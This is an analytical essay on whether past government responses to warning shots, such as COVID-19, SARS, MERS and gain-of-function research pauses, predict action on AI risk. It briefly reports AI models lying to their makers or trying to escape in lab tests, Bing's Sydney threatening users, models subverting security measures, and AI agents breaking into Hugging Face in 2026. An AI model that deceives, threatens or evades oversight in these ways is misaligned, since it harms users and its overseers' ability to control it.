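# Do past responses to warning shots predict how governments will act on AI risk?

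## The argument from COVID-19 and the reply that competence varies

In debates about AI policy, a warning shot is an event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. The event may itself do great harm. A near miss is a warning shot that did far less harm than it could have, such as when a dangerous virus leaks from a laboratory but infects only one technician. Many people who expect advanced AI to become dangerous also expect warning shots along the way, and some of them count on governments to act after one.

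A forecaster who wants to put a number on that hope must estimate how likely an adequate response is, given a warning shot about AI. This requires a reference class, the set of past cases that provides a starting probability. People cite COVID-19 first because it was recent and enormous, and specialists had warned of a pandemic for years. The argument over what it implies for AI goes back largely to a short October 2022 post by Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems smarter than people.

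### Soares's argument

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalled advice he gave in early 2021 to effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the money and staff for work on both pandemic and AI risk. He told them to do all they could to make governments sane about biological risk after COVID-19, because this was a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, which involves experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between mammals. The argument can be set out as the following premises.

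1. COVID-19 was a very large warning shot. It cost trillions of dollars and, on Soares's figure, tens of millions of lives.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research was an easy request. Governments often pay for the laboratories themselves, no industry depends on the work, and the interests in its favour amount to a handful of researchers who find it exciting and possibly useful.
3. Advocates tried hard, and governments did almost nothing. They agreed on no global ban or equivalent, went on funding the risky research, and put no serious money into measures that would help.
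4. AI is much harder. Enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. Governments that failed the easier test should therefore be expected to fail the harder one.

The size of the event is not in serious dispute. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, puts the pandemic's toll at between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. The link between the event and the request is shakier. COVID-19 is a warning about gain-of-function research only if such research might have caused it, and scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, took up this difficulty in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even a remote chance that a laboratory had killed millions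 of people should have been enough, they argue, given how few scientists do the riskiest work and how little anyone has gained from it. As a calculation of costs and benefits that is hard to fault. As a prediction about politics it leaves something out, since an unproven cause gives every opponent of a ban an easy reply, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that the quarrel over origins has made the issue more partisan and a ban harder to get. (They also note that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for the research, with little coordination abroad.)

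Readers of the 2022 post most often challenged the claim that advocates had tried. Several asked what the effort had consisted of, and one pointed out that nobody in the discussion had listed any campaigns or policy papers. A reader who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic reported the opposite experience, and came away thinking that influence was easy and that too few people were seeking it. Another said that about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of the Biden administration's main spending bill, partly for lack of grassroots support. These are anecdotes, but if few people pushed, and only for a short time, the failure is weaker evidence about what governments will do under pressure.

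Soares considered two ways someone could accept the story about COVID-19 and still be hopeful about AI. One is that handling AI may require only small, imprecise help from governments. He admitted that he did not really understand this view and doubted that he could state it to its holders' satisfaction. He guessed that the government might need only to refrain from breaking up a company that is about to solve the technical problem, or to keep authoritarian states from getting there first. He thought it defensible to say that nobody ever needed the government's support, but he rejected the view that the support is needed and a warning shot can be trusted to produce it.

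One commenter, who broadly agreed with Soares, made a better case for this reply than Soares had. The commenter argued that governments have a lot of inertia, and that some of what people want from them on AI is already familiar, such as subsidies for computing, sanctions on a rival and antitrust suits against large companies. An official may use a measure he knows more readily than he would cancel a $600,000 grant to a virologist. But the familiar measures may not reduce the danger. Other participants answered that breaking up companies could intensify the race between them, and that a government that treats AI as a matter of national security may try to build it before China does.

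Another reply is that the advisers were inexperienced. Effective altruists had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years and were mostly young, and on this view they would hold senior posts in twenty years and get more done. If inexperience explains the failure, then the failure reveals little about governments with experienced advisers. Soares had some sympathy for this reply but doubted that sane advisers have much effect at any age, and he wished for a test of it as decisive as the one COVID-19 had given. He compared it to a party activist's confidence that his party will soon become popular, win power and carry out his programme. He wrote that anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the voices of reason would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021. That demand is fair, though not impossible to meet. Another participant replied that activists outside effective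 altruism consider six to ten years a normal wait for significant legislation, with many failures along the way, so it was early to judge after less than two years.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The conclusion that AI policy will fail assumes that problems can be ranked by difficulty on a single scale, and that a government that fails at one problem must fail at every harder one. The five premises don't include this assumption. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that he had heard only one viable counterargument, which is that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder, because governments are big and diverse and behave strangely. On this view, there is still some hope that governments will act sanely on AI, especially after warning shots. He put that hope at 10%, with a question mark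 after the number. He also made the shorter argument that COVID-19 is only one example, which is not overwhelming evidence.

The tentative 10% estimate is only a modest rebuttal. Kokotajlo and Soares both thought failure was likely, but disagreed about whether the chance of success was worth planning around.

Kokotajlo wrote that his reply would be much more convincing if people could point to governments that had behaved sanely on topics that seem harder than COVID-19. He asked for the three best examples, judged by both their similarity to AI risk and the competence of the response. He suggested the repair of computer systems before the year 2000 (Y2K) and the ban on biological weapons. Other suggestions in the discussion were the phase-out of CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), the taboo on chemical weapons, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons, though there was a worry that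 most of these had been easier. One participant recalled a finding by the futurist Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Armies had found chemical weapons of little use against strong opponents, and manufacturers could replace CFCs. AI does not fit this pattern well, because it is profitable and a great many people want it.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest item on that list for Soares to account for. States have had far stronger reasons to want the bomb than anyone has to want gain-of-function research, so keeping the number of nuclear powers small looks harder than restricting that research. But a commenter noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from building bombs and could coerce their allies. Still, if the nuclear case was even slightly harder, it shows that governments can fail at an easier task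 and succeed at a harder one. One such case refutes the strict version of the assumption, but it is much weaker evidence against a looser version, in which failure at an easy task only makes failure at a hard one more likely.

The looser version is the one worth testing, and the commenter who defended familiar policy tools stated it most clearly. Governments may well have a general factor of sanity, the commenter wrote, but any particular government's competence also varies tremendously from task to task. General competence here means the part of a government's performance that is common to all topics, as opposed to the part specific to one topic. A failure on pandemics is evidence about both parts together, and only the common part carries over to AI. How much forecasters should change their predictions after COVID-19 therefore depends on the relative size of the two parts, which nobody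 in the 2022 discussion tried to measure. One participant thought the specific part was so large and so accidental that it would be better to stop looking for cases that resemble AI and ask what makes governments more or less competent in general.

### Two readings of the evidence

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Soares wrote like someone who had assumed that governments act rationally, found that they do not, and concluded that they are hopeless. The critic listed cases of sensible or at least strong action, some of it taken before any disaster: the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Y2K, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons of the former Soviet Union. On this account, a government's response depends on details that differ from case to case: whether the danger threatens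 the decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, and whether officials have a response ready, a good story to tell about it, and influential advisers who want it.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that the list missed the point. In Soares's view, AI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, even counting their nuclear and Y2K successes, so placing much hope in governments would require clear signs that advocates can get at least one government to perform better than any has before. COVID-19 mattered because it was probably the last good chance to test whether they can. If advocates could not even raise the response to the level governments had reached on other problems, they had failed that test by a wide margin.

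There are therefore two different arguments from COVID-19. In the first, COVID-19 is a sample of how governments perform after a warning shot. Other samples count equally, so a few good ones (perhaps the ozone layer or nuclear arms control) should raise the estimate for AI. In Bensinger's version, COVID-19 is a test of whether outsiders can push a government to do better than its own record. A list of past successes hardly affects this argument, since he grants the successes and holds that AI needs more. The relevant evidence would be cases in which scientists or campaigners got a government to do something it would not otherwise have done, along with some measure of how hard they pushed. The doubts about the effort after COVID-19 therefore weaken this argument most.

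Bensinger's version also depends much less on COVID-19 than it first appears to. It rests almost entirely on the premise that AI is harder than every problem governments have solved, and someone who accepts that premise will be pessimistic whatever happened to virology grants. Bensinger more or less conceded this when he called the claim overdetermined. Someone who thinks that a few rules on the largest AI developers would do much to reduce the risk has no reason to require so much of governments, and for that person the ordinary record of governments is the right evidence.

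MIRI itself still sought government action. In its 2024 communications strategy, it announced that it was putting policy and communications ahead of technical research, to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems. It expected this to be difficult but still called it "the most viable path". This is compatible with the pessimism of 2022, because the most viable path may still have only a small chance of success.

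A more recent objection is that the comparison uses the wrong cases. *Warning shots*, an essay from August 2026, was published after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that in most past disasters politicians could put off acting because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident, it says, could kill everyone, including politicians, and leaders who understand this should treat it as they would a possible war. The essay's best precedent is the atomic bomb, whose power governments understood before they had seen one explode. But COVID-19 put a British prime minister in intensive care and an American president in hospital, and it is not obvious that either country prepared better for the next pandemic as a result. The argument also depends on leaders coming to believe in the danger, and one reader objected that most people change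 such beliefs after something visceral happens to them, seldom because of an abstract prediction.

### Who decides that an event was a warning

Everything above assumes that people will recognize a warning shot. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, denied this in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. A warning shot, he wrote, is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Some observers saw a system with dangerous tendencies that it could not yet act on, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, and soon a source of jokes. Gwern argued that early attempts at deception by an AI system will usually look like this, for the same reason that a small child's death threat is funny. If he is right, someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot has not committed to responding to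 any particular event, because he will count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces him.

Near misses are especially open to conflicting interpretations, because nothing terrible happened. One official concludes that disaster was close, while another points to decades of nuclear false alarms without a nuclear war and concludes that the system works. Gwern connects the second reaction with what accident researchers call the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gets used to faults that have not yet hurt anyone. After a plane crash or a factory explosion, investigators usually find a string of earlier faults that people had come to tolerate.

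Reactions to AI so far provide some evidence for his view. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 people would say that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen models do both in laboratory tests, and the general reaction had been indifference. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* offers an explanation. Its author saw the arrival of ChatGPT as a warning shot and attributes this to years of earlier thought about what such a machine would mean, while people without that preparation saw a clever chatbot. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is more hopeful about the right kind of event, such as catching a model subverting its security measures in a way that only misaligned aims would explain. That might well settle the matter among specialists, but legislators would still have to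 rely on the specialists' judgment.

The definition of a warning shot partly determines what past cases can show. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined it as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people much more worried about AI and more supportive of work on its safety. This definition excludes events that moved nobody, so the failures drop out of the sample. Gwern keeps the term for events that did no harm, which would make COVID-19 a disaster rather than a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot* requires a public display of misalignment, a criterion that suits only AI. Defining a warning shot as an event that revealed a danger, whether or not anyone drew the lesson, keeps the failures in the sample. Hindsight remains a problem, since historians know which dangers turned out to be real. Political scientists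 use a related term, the focusing event, for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that can put a problem on the agenda. Such an event draws attention but does not settle what people will conclude from it.

Governments may draw the wrong conclusion from a warning shot. Bensinger had warned separately that the effects of one are hard to predict and more likely bad than good. An alarming event may make people more afraid without helping them understand the problem. Governments might then regulate the most careful developers and leave the reckless ones alone, or decide that such a powerful technology deserves far more investment. Bensinger gave some estimates, which he called very unreliable, for a world in which human-level AI arrives in 2050 with a 1% chance of going well. He put the chance that a warning shot in 2023 would make no major difference at 85%, that it would make matters a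 lot worse at 12%, and that it would make them a lot better at 3%. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. The paper argues that such a response requires, among other things, that the event come early enough, that people blame AI for it and become hostile to further development rather than enthusiastic, and that a workable policy with well-placed advocates be ready.

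### Three levels of response

Whether governments "responded" to an event depends heavily on which of three tests is used. Visible action includes hearings, inquiries, task forces, statements and voluntary pledges. Binding action means a law, a treaty, an enforceable rule or a funded programme aimed at the cause of the danger. An adequate response, which is what Soares and his critics mean by a sane one, is binding action that is proportionate to the danger and continues after attention fades. Every case from the pandemics to the AI incidents of 2026 should be judged by all three tests, because a government can easily pass one and fail the next.

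Part of the disagreement over COVID-19 comes from mixing different standards for judging a response, so both sides could be right. Soares was comparing the results with an adequate response when he wrote that advocates had achieved approximately nothing. A reader replied with examples of binding action, or the prospect of it: Congress had still approved, or was discussing, sums of half a billion and two billion dollars for preparedness.

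Forecasts require the same care. In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and asked how likely the United States was to limit the computing power used to train AI models by 2025. The median answer was 10%, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. The organisers defined this as a disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to voice concern in public. The 30% was therefore the chance of a binding limit after an official had already voiced concern. Only five or six people, on average, answered each question, and Metaculus cautioned against treating the results as authoritative. Taken at face value, the results still put the chance of an adequate response by this route below 30%, since a limit on computing power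 can be too loose to matter or can lapse once news coverage fades.

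## Pandemic near misses before 2020: swine flu, SARS and MERS

Governments had several warnings about new respiratory viruses before COVID-19, most notably swine flu at an American army base in 1976, SARS in 2003, H1N1 influenza in 2009 and MERS in South Korea in 2015. Each did far less harm than officials had reason to fear. Because different governments faced much the same danger, the cases show how much responses to one kind of warning can vary.

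### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with influenza, and one who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine virus in four of the cases. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned, specialists were worried because the virus appeared to pass from person to person and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Experts also believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. At Fort Dix, one man was known to have died and 13 to have fallen sick. Blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, though *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) estimates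 230. Searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other camps and abroad found no further spread between people.

The CDC's advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued over numbers in the meeting. They also had a production deadline. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and would soon slaughter the roosters, after which they would need months to start again. One adviser, Russell Alexander, raised the possibility of stockpiling the vaccine until there was evidence of spread, but the group never discussed what evidence would justify starting vaccinations. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then sent his superiors a single proposal that covered both making the vaccine and offering it to the entire population. He argued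 that the administration could tolerate wasted money better than avoidable deaths.

President Ford announced the programme less than six weeks after the laboratory's finding, and Congress provided $135 million. Few governments have gone from a first signal to funded action so fast. But the manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries, so Congress had to pass a second law in August. Injections began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people had died after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended the programme for a few days, although investigators found no link to the vaccine. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Early figures put the risk among vaccinated people at about eleven times the normal level, which still meant only about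 one case per 105,000. That risk would have been easy to accept during an epidemic, but none had occurred. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

None of this proves that Ford was wrong to order the vaccine. A 2% chance of another 1918 would justify spending far more than $135 million. Neustadt and Fineberg object mainly that Sencer combined the decision to manufacture the vaccine with the decision to inject it, and that nobody specified in advance what would change the plan. Sencer, who is not a neutral witness, later defended the program with a colleague in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, but concede that the decision to begin injections on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak is open to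 serious question.

Five years after the 1976 swine flu programme, little remained of the US response except a written plan. The United States wrote this plan, its first for a pandemic, in 1978, and the CDC began buying influenza vaccine for people at high risk, partly to create a delivery system that could be expanded in an emergency. According to Iskander and colleagues, the CDC had planned to buy 8 to 9 million doses. It bought 3.4 million for the first winter and 2.4 million for the second, and budget constraints ended the purchases after 1980. The 1976 programme's reputation also hurt the effort. When the health department asked Congress for permanent authority in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". Sencer had already lost his job, and an ambitious official could reasonably have concluded that it was safer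 to wait.

### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002 and reached more than two dozen countries. About 8,100 people caught it and 774 died. *Occupational health responses to COVID‐19* (Koh and Goh, 2020) puts the fatality rate at 9.6%. Health workers stopped it by July 2003 with isolation and quarantine, without a vaccine. They were partly lucky, because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill.

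Chinese officials had concealed the SARS outbreak for months, and the International Health Regulations gave other countries little ground to complain, because they required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new regulations in 2005, which took effect in 2007. A state must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event could become an international emergency, and must maintain the capacity to detect such events. These rules are binding under international law and have outlasted the attention that SARS attracted, but they carry no penalty for a state that fails to report an event or build the capacity to detect one.

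Taiwan was among the places with the most SARS cases. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster* reports 668 likely cases and 181 deaths there, although the WHO later discarded about half of the cases. Some of what Taiwan had in place by 2020 predates SARS. Its disease-control law and its own centre for disease control date from 1999, a year after an enterovirus outbreak. SARS exposed gaps in them. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* describes how some infected travellers hid where they had been to escape quarantine. The government afterwards tightened the law and set up a national command centre for epidemics. These arrangements still worked 17 years later. Taiwanese officials were screening passengers from Wuhan by New Year's Eve 2019. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* recounts that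 they quickly updated the airport temperature checks and border quarantine they had used in 2003. They also linked travel records to health-insurance files, so doctors no longer had to rely on patients to disclose their travel history.

Canada had 44 SARS deaths, more than any other country outside Asia. In 2004 it created a national public health agency, headed by a chief public health officer, and both still exist. But Ontario, the province with most of the deaths, bought tens of millions of protective masks after SARS and then let them expire without replacing them. A stockpile is easier to neglect than an agency, which has staff and a budget that somebody will defend every year.

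### H1N1 in 2009

The United States had few SARS cases and no deaths. It prepared for a pandemic mainly because of H5N1 bird flu, which reappeared in people in 2003. The virus killed around 60% of known patients but rarely spread from person to person. The White House published a national strategy in 2005, state health departments eventually received $550 million, and the government began to buy enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population. This episode suggests that governments can act before a threat causes mass deaths.

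The virus that did spread, in April 2009, was a new H1N1 strain that was mild for most people. *Heading off the next pandemic* lists 18,500 deaths worldwide and between 8,870 and 18,300 in the United States. These figures are not comparable, because the WHO counted laboratory-confirmed deaths, while the American range was an estimate. Researchers led by the CDC later estimated between about 150,000 and 575,000 deaths worldwide, still a small fraction of the toll in 1918.

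Because the pandemic was mild, critics called the response an overreaction. Two Canadian doctors, in an article quoted by Inside Story, complained that the WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus arrived that met the new definition but not the old one. They blamed rigid planning. Other critics suspected the drug companies, which had sold governments large amounts of vaccine. The WHO asked an outside committee to investigate, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 response. In 2011 the committee reported no evidence of misconduct, but it faulted the WHO for lacking a usable measure of severity and warned that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic. Part of the problem can't be solved, because officials can usually see that a virus is spreading before they can tell how many people it will kill, and they must order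 vaccine in the meantime.

American officials in 2009 had carefully studied the 1976 swine flu response. Even so, *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found a mismatch between what the government said about the H1N1 vaccine, what the media reported and what the public believed about its safety.

The clearest failure after 2009 was in restocking masks, which needed no new law and had no organised opponents. During the pandemic the federal stockpile released about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, and the government replaced at most a small part of them. Congress was cutting budgets by 2011, and the stockpile's managers gave priority to drugs against anthrax and smallpox, which have no ordinary commercial market. Early in 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million usable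 respirators. The government had taken binding action when it built the reserve, but that action lapsed because restocking was never the most urgent item in any year's budget.

### MERS in South Korea in 2015

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, was first identified in 2012 and has killed about a third of known patients. A single traveller brought it to South Korea in May 2015. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* reports 186 cases and 36 deaths there (the official death toll later rose to 38). The outbreak was the largest outside the Middle East, and most of the spread happened inside hospitals.

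Officials had known about MERS for three years but had done little about it. *Infectious disease-related laws* notes that the disease was not on the country's list of notifiable infections when the first patients tested positive. State auditors later criticised the health authorities for starting their investigation late and ending it early. Testing was also a bottleneck. According to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, the central disease-control agency ran every test until the end of May, when it brought in 17 regional laboratories. Commercial laboratories and 40 hospitals followed within about a week. The ministry had also infuriated the public by refusing at first to name the affected hospitals.

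The reforms addressed these failures directly. The National Assembly amended the infectious-disease law to require disclosure of information during an epidemic. In 2016 the government also created an emergency authorization for diagnostic tests. Normally a test kit must pass a full review before laboratories can use it on patients. Under the new procedure, the disease-control agency can request tests in an emergency, and the drug-safety ministry can clear them for temporary use after a much shorter review.

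South Korea needed the procedure less than five years after MERS. It cleared its first COVID-19 kit in the first week of February 2020, when it had only a handful of cases, and could run more than 15,000 tests a day before the end of that month, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. The reform was far from complete. *COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that the government had not built the specialised infectious-disease hospitals and had left the disease-control agency under the health ministry. The case also doesn't show how long such reforms last. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* links the public's readiness in 2020 to how recent MERS was, and it is impossible to know how much of that readiness would have remained by 2030.

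### Did SARS and MERS explain East Asia's early success?

Taiwan had reported 679 cases of COVID-19 and 7 deaths by the end of November 2020, although forecasters at Johns Hopkins University had expected it to be among the places with the most cases. Commentators often credit results like these to experience with SARS, or with MERS in South Korea's case. But one country's success after one outbreak could have many causes, and several studies have compared larger groups of countries.

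Ru, Yang and Zou (2021), in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared countries with and without SARS infections in 2003. They report that people in the SARS countries searched Google more intensively for information about the new disease in late January 2020. People there also complied better with distancing rules, and their governments acted earlier. All these differences were larger where SARS had killed people. Memory of SARS could explain this pattern, but so could being close to the new outbreak. The places with the most SARS deaths were mostly China and its neighbours, and people in Hong Kong had good reason to search for news from Wuhan whatever they remembered of 2003.

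Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, looked at cases and deaths instead, using data from up to 99 countries. They compared 21 characteristics that predated the pandemic, including population, age, wealth and SARS experience, measured by the number of SARS cases in 2002 and 2003. They ran a separate regression across all the countries for each week of 2020 and averaged the results. Countries with more SARS experience had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths. They estimated that a country one standard deviation above another in SARS experience had roughly 30% to 40% fewer deaths a week, other things equal. SARS experience also ranked third, behind population and tourism, among the characteristics that accounted for differences in case numbers.

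This is a respectable result, but at least three quarters of the sample had recorded no SARS cases, so the estimate depends on about two dozen places, many of them close together. Some of the other coefficients are also reason for caution. Happier, richer and more democratic countries appear to have done worse, perhaps partly because they counted their dead more fully. Chang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. The regression counts only SARS cases, of which South Korea had three, so it does not measure the effect of MERS.

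The main rival explanations are trust, age and borders. In the same regressions, countries where 10 percentage points more of the public trusted the government had about 7% fewer deaths. This effect is smaller than the one for SARS, though the two are hard to separate if handling an epidemic well raises trust. Age put Japan, South Korea and Taiwan at a disadvantage, because all three have old populations and a population nine years older had about twice as many deaths. This may help explain why they did worse than some young countries, and it makes their advantage over Europe more impressive.

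Border control is a stronger alternative explanation. Taiwan is an island and South Korea is effectively one, so both could control arrivals more easily than Belgium could. New Zealand and Australia had seven SARS cases between them and no SARS deaths, yet they had only 25 and 909 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Japan, with about 125 million people, had no SARS cases and fewer than 4,000 COVID-19 deaths that year. Canada lost more than 15,000 people despite its experience with SARS. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* makes a similar point about the United States, which did badly despite having had cases of both SARS and MERS, although its experience was limited because neither disease killed anyone there.

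Earlier outbreaks were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success in 2020, but they probably helped. The most convincing evidence comes from specific policy changes rather than averages. South Korea ran short of tests in 2015, changed its rules in 2016 and used the new rules in 2020. Trust and geography do not easily explain that sequence.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

A government can also get a warning without an outbreak. In October 2016 British ministers and officials spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and resources would not be enough, and identified care for the elderly as a weak point. Officials drafted emergency legislation, which they later drew on for the Coronavirus Act of 2020, but much of the other work stalled when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving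 the European Union without a deal. The government published the report only in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

Cygnus also rehearsed the wrong disease, influenza. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, critics blamed the government for relying on an influenza plan early in its response to COVID-19, and Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, expressed regret over it. Yet a smaller exercise in 2016, Alice, had simulated a MERS outbreak in Britain, months after the real one in South Korea. The public inquiry into the pandemic later recommended that governments publish the findings of every exercise within three months and an action plan within six, which would at least make it harder to shelve a report quietly.

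The American counterpart, Crimson Contagion, was a series of exercises between January and August 2019. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. In the scenario, a bird flu (H7N9) that could spread between people emerged in China, travelled with tourists and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that a draft assessment found the country unprepared and that the Trump administration then did little about it. This is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus, because the first American case of COVID-19 came only about five months after the last exercise. That was enough time for a government to settle which agency was in charge, but not to rebuild its mask supply.

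Britain and South Korea learned about weaknesses in their pandemic preparedness within about a year and a half of each other. South Korea had patient deaths, an audit and an angry public, and its legislature acted, while Britain had a confidential report. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Britain needed more than knowledge of its weaknesses to act on them.

### Lasting reforms and false alarms

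The record is mixed even within one country. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a virus that disappeared, prepared seriously for a bird flu that barely spread, and then failed to replace its masks after a real pandemic. South Korea and Taiwan, which had both suffered deaths at home, kept the most useful parts of their reforms until they needed them. Ontario had also suffered deaths, but it let its masks expire. Laws and permanent agencies, which continue unless somebody abolishes them, were the most likely to last, while stockpiles and vaccine purchases lapsed as soon as nobody renewed the money.

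An alarm that proves false can make the next one harder to act on. The evidence for this is clearest after 1976, when Sencer lost his post and senators ridiculed his former agency. Critics complained just as loudly of overreaction after 2009, but it is less clear how much this contributed to the neglect of the mask stockpile, since budget cuts alone would explain the neglect. The damage also fades, and by 2005 the United States was again spending heavily on pandemic influenza on the same agency's advice.

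The East Asian cases are only partial evidence against Soares's argument. Governments there responded to a warning about disease with binding measures and kept them up for years, which he did not see after COVID-19. But faster tests, quarantine powers and a command centre are familiar tools for protecting a population once an outbreak has begun, whereas Soares's test case, a limit on gain-of-function research, is meant to prevent outbreaks.

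## Restrictions on gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Soares judged governments on what they did about gain-of-function research between early 2020 and October 2022. Scientists had by then argued about these experiments for more than a decade, and the United States had already paused and resumed funding for some of them. It has since tightened its rules twice, and in July 2026 it announced a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work.

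### The ferret experiments

In 2011 virologists disagreed about whether H5N1, the deadly bird flu that prompted the American pandemic planning of 2005, would ever spread easily between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, funded two teams that tried to find out what changes would allow the virus to do so. They used ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do.

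Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam made three genetic changes to an H5N1 virus from Indonesia, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, which favored the variants that grew best in a ferret's airways. When the team caged healthy ferrets next to infected ones, close enough to share air but not to touch, most of the healthy animals became infected. The airborne viruses had only five mutations in common. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with the 2009 pandemic virus and got a similar result. The ferrets that caught either virus through the air survived, so neither team had shown that a virus as deadly as H5N1 could spread this way, though many early news reports assumed it.

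Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, or that a published method could help someone start one deliberately. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals to leave out the details. It had never made such a request before. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full within months.

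### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

Researchers imposed the first restriction on themselves. In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might help H5N1 spread between mammals. They later extended it to a year. The pause involved a small number of laboratories and only one kind of virus, and it bound only the scientists who signed.

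The government's own first rules required reviews. From March 2012, federal agencies had to check their projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for "dual-use" experiments, meaning legitimate research that could be used to cause harm. In 2013, the health department added a special review of funding for work that would make H5N1 more transmissible. Neither rule banned any experiments or applied to laboratories that received no federal money.

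Three accidents in government laboratories then changed the politics. In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had failed to kill anthrax bacteria before passing them on, which may have exposed about 75 CDC staff. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC also admitted that it had contaminated a sample of a mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory, and that its leaders did not learn of this for weeks. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. But they happened at some of the best-run laboratories in the country, which made it hard to argue that a more dangerous virus could never escape.

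In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked laboratories already doing such work to pause, regardless of who funded it. The pause affected about 20 NIH projects, but NIH soon let roughly half of them continue, including work on animal models of MERS.

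The three near misses in 2014 caused no casualties, yet they led to a binding restriction within four months, much faster than COVID-19 did. Nobody disputed what had happened or who was responsible, and the government could stop the work by withholding its own funding.

### Review committees and the 2024 policy

The pause lasted until December 2017, when the first Trump administration replaced it with case-by-case review. A health department committee would weigh the risks and benefits of any proposal likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", one that could spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. The framework exempted work for disease surveillance and vaccine development, and any research the health department did not fund. The committee reviewed only projects that the funding agency referred to it, and had received only about three by 2022. NIH never referred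 its grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because its staff judged that those viruses were not known to infect people.

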